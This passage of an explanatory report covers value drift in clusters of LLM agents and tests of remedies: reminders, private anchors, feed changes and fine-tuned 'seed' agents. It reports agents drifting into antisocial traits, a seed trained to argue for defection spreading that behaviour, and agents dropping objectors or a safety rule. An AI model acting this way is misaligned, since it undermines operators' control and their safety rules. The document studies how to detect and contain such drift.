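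Before the game, the researchers identified the traits on which an agent scored above 0.85. Each trait reminder repeated the prompt and added a statement that fitted one of these traits, such as "It is important to treat other people with kindness and respect." The researchers describe the reminders as intermittent, but the reminders worked best when given before every response and had almost no effect when given in a quarter of the turns.

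The reminder statements came from the same sets of questions as the tests, so an agent's later answers may partly repeat what it had just read. Repetition cannot fully explain the improvement, because scores for antisocial traits also improved and the reminders did not mention those traits. However, a questionnaire does not measure whether the agents treated one another better in the game.

Reminders of this kind also reinforce the model's own leanings, whether or not the operator wants that. Llama agents scored above 0.85 on risk-seeking in about 95% of the games with an intervention, so some of their reminders could have encouraged them to take risks. The railway company would do better to write its own reminder that every part needs a valid certificate and show it before each order. Chang and colleagues tested reminders only in mixed groups, so their effect in a like-minded cluster is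 an inference.

#### Asking agents to consider others

Hashemi and Macy tested a milder prompt, which they call Chain of Social Thought, on Chirper.ai. They selected 500 agents that had posted toxic messages and asked each whether it would share one of its own toxic posts again. Half of the agents first read a sentence asking them to consider how the post could affect others' emotions. These agents were 43% less willing to share the post than the other half.

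The agents came from a platform where they had chosen whom to follow, but the researchers questioned them individually and did not select agents with like-minded contacts. The researchers also measured what the agents said they were willing to do, not what they later posted. The added sentence hints at the desired answer, so an agent might give that answer and still post the same message the next day when nobody asks. It is unknown whether the effect would last through a month in a hostile community.

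#### Protecting an agent's own view

Fadel and colleagues propose three prompt changes intended to slow agents' convergence. One has each agent ground its reasoning in its assigned role, and another changes how it sees and weighs its neighbours' arguments. The third, called Private Anchor, has the agent write a private reply as well as the public one that its neighbours read. A separate model compares each new private reply with a stored record of the agent's view. The record can change if the agent gives a reason for its new view, but the program leaves it unchanged if the agent is merely following the group.

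This could help an operator that assigned a sceptic to a team and wants that agent to stay sceptical. It might not protect the railway's safety rule, because an agent can give a reason for dropping a rule, and a private record can also preserve a bad priority. Fadel and colleagues' groups also began with agents on both sides, so their results may not apply to a cluster that starts in agreement.

After an agent has drifted, an operator can reset it by deleting its conversation and memory. This also deletes everything useful the agent had learned on the job, and the drift can return if the team's shared notes still reflect it.

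### Changing what agents see on a platform

Reminders do not change the clusters. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, instead tried to weaken clusters that agents had formed themselves. They simulated a platform with 500 GPT-4o-mini agents, each with a persona based on a respondent to an American election survey. The agents could post, repost and follow one another. When deciding what to repost, an agent saw five posts from accounts it followed and five from other accounts. Popular posts were more likely to appear in the second group.

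The agents sorted themselves by party. Larooij and Törnberg measured this by subtracting the number of links within parties from the number between them and dividing by the total. The result averaged -0.84, meaning that about 92% of links stayed within a party. More partisan agents also had slightly more followers. The researchers then tried six changes, in stronger forms than a real platform would probably accept.

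| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Show strangers' posts in order of time | Attention spread much more evenly, but the link between extremity and influence grew stronger |
| Show widely reposted posts less often | Attention spread somewhat more evenly, with no effect on sorting by party |
| Show more posts from the other party | Little effect on any measure |
| Favour posts that show empathy and reasoning | Slightly more links between parties and less advantage for partisans, but attention became more concentrated |
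| Hide follower and repost counts | Agents followed and reposted more, with little effect on sorting |
| Hide users' biographies when agents choose whom to follow | Little effect on any measure |

Favouring empathetic and reasoned posts reduced sorting the most, from -0.84 to -0.74, but about 87% of links were still within a party. Even this reduction is uncertain, because one of the five runs without any change also had a score of -0.74.

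This is one of the few tests on clusters of similar agents, and its results are discouraging. It measured whom the agents followed and reposted, not whether their views changed, so it shows how hard such clusters are to break up but not whether breaking them up would stop drift. Piao and colleagues did measure opinions, and their results were also discouraging, since contact with opponents alone barely moderated agents. The changes to the feed also affected only half of the posts each agent saw. An operator that assigns agents to teams has more control and could decide who receives whose messages.

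### Adding an agent that holds the intended values

If agents influence one another, an operator might use that influence by placing one reliable agent in each cluster. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls this alignment propagation and tests it in a game between two teams of five. In each of ten rounds, team members argued in turn and then voted on whether to cooperate with the other team or defect. Each team earned 3 points if both cooperated and lost 3 if both defected. If only one team defected, it gained 6 points and the other team lost points.

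The researchers call the reliable agent a seed. To make it, they had a larger model play 10,000 games and kept examples in which it cooperated and argued for cooperation on principle. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on these examples. Teams of five unmodified Qwen agents cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. Teams with one seed cooperated in 62.2% of rounds in scenarios that the training had not covered.

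Most of the increase depended on the seed's arguments. When the seed could only announce its vote, cooperation was 38%. Replacing the seed with an agent fine-tuned on general reasoning examples also raised cooperation, to 41%. The arguments for cooperation therefore seem to account for a little over 20 of the 37 percentage points. The effect varied by scenario. In a later set of runs, one seed raised cooperation from 38% to 80% when teams were sharing out computer chips, but only from 32% to 36% in a trade war.

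The researchers also replaced the seeds with unmodified agents in teams that had reached high cooperation. In teams that had had one seed, cooperation fell from 92.6% to 64.3%, still far above the original rate. The program had deleted the earlier arguments, but agents could still see the outcome of the previous round, and seeing that cooperation had succeeded may have been enough to sustain it. To find out whether the seeds had a lasting effect, the researchers would need to have the same agents play a new game.

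A single seed can have this much effect only if every agent hears it. In a second simulation, 100 agents had to trade two kinds of food in pairs to survive. Trades between two ordinary agents succeeded 34.8% of the time with no seeds and 34.5% of the time when 20% of the population were seeds. The rate was 30.2% with 40% seeds and rose only when half the population were seeds, to 38.2%. The railway company should therefore have a seed agent write to the whole team, not to one buyer at a time.

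The ordinary team members in the voting game ran on one model, had the same instructions and usually preferred to defect. They come fairly close to a like-minded cluster with one dissenter, although their shared preference came from the model and the game, not from hearing only one another for a long time. An operator may not need to train the dissenter, since Gemini 3.1 Pro prompted to cooperate did better than the trained seed.

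### Why mixing groups can spread an error

The same method can spread bad behaviour. When Hsing and colleagues trained another seed to argue for defection and placed it in a team of Llama 3.1 8B agents, cooperation fell from 62% to 13%. Contact between agents spreads whatever the more persuasive agent argues for, whether or not the operator wants it.

Suppose the railway's brake team has started to accept uncertified parts and its signal team has not. If the company merges the teams, the signal team's agents may point out the rule and correct the error. They may instead learn from the brake team that nobody checks certificates, and start accepting uncertified parts too. Keeping the teams apart would have confined the problem to the brakes.

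A benevolent agent in a group does not reliably cancel the influence of a malicious one. In Chang and colleagues' mixed groups, which contained one of each, the ordinary DeepSeek and Llama agents still became more antisocial than they did among copies of themselves. According to the calculation with De Marzo and colleagues' formula, merging two opposed clusters could let the model's own leaning prevail, which helps only if that leaning matches what the operator intended.

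Mixed groups may not stay mixed. *Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity* (Törnberg, 2026) describes a simple simulation whose agents follow fixed rules and do not run on language models. The agents had no preference for similar company and left a community only when almost everyone in it disagreed with them. Each departure made the community a little more uniform and could drive out the next dissenter, so mixed communities could end up highly uniform. Personalised feeds sometimes reduced this separation, because agents that saw more agreeable posts were less likely to leave.

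Agents in a company's team usually cannot leave, but Shen and colleagues' proposal writers produced a similar result by dropping objectors from their emails. The railway company could try a merger using copies of a few agents from each team that cannot place real orders, and test each team's copies separately before and after. It should also check the message logs to see whether agents from the signal team still get replies when they mention certificates.
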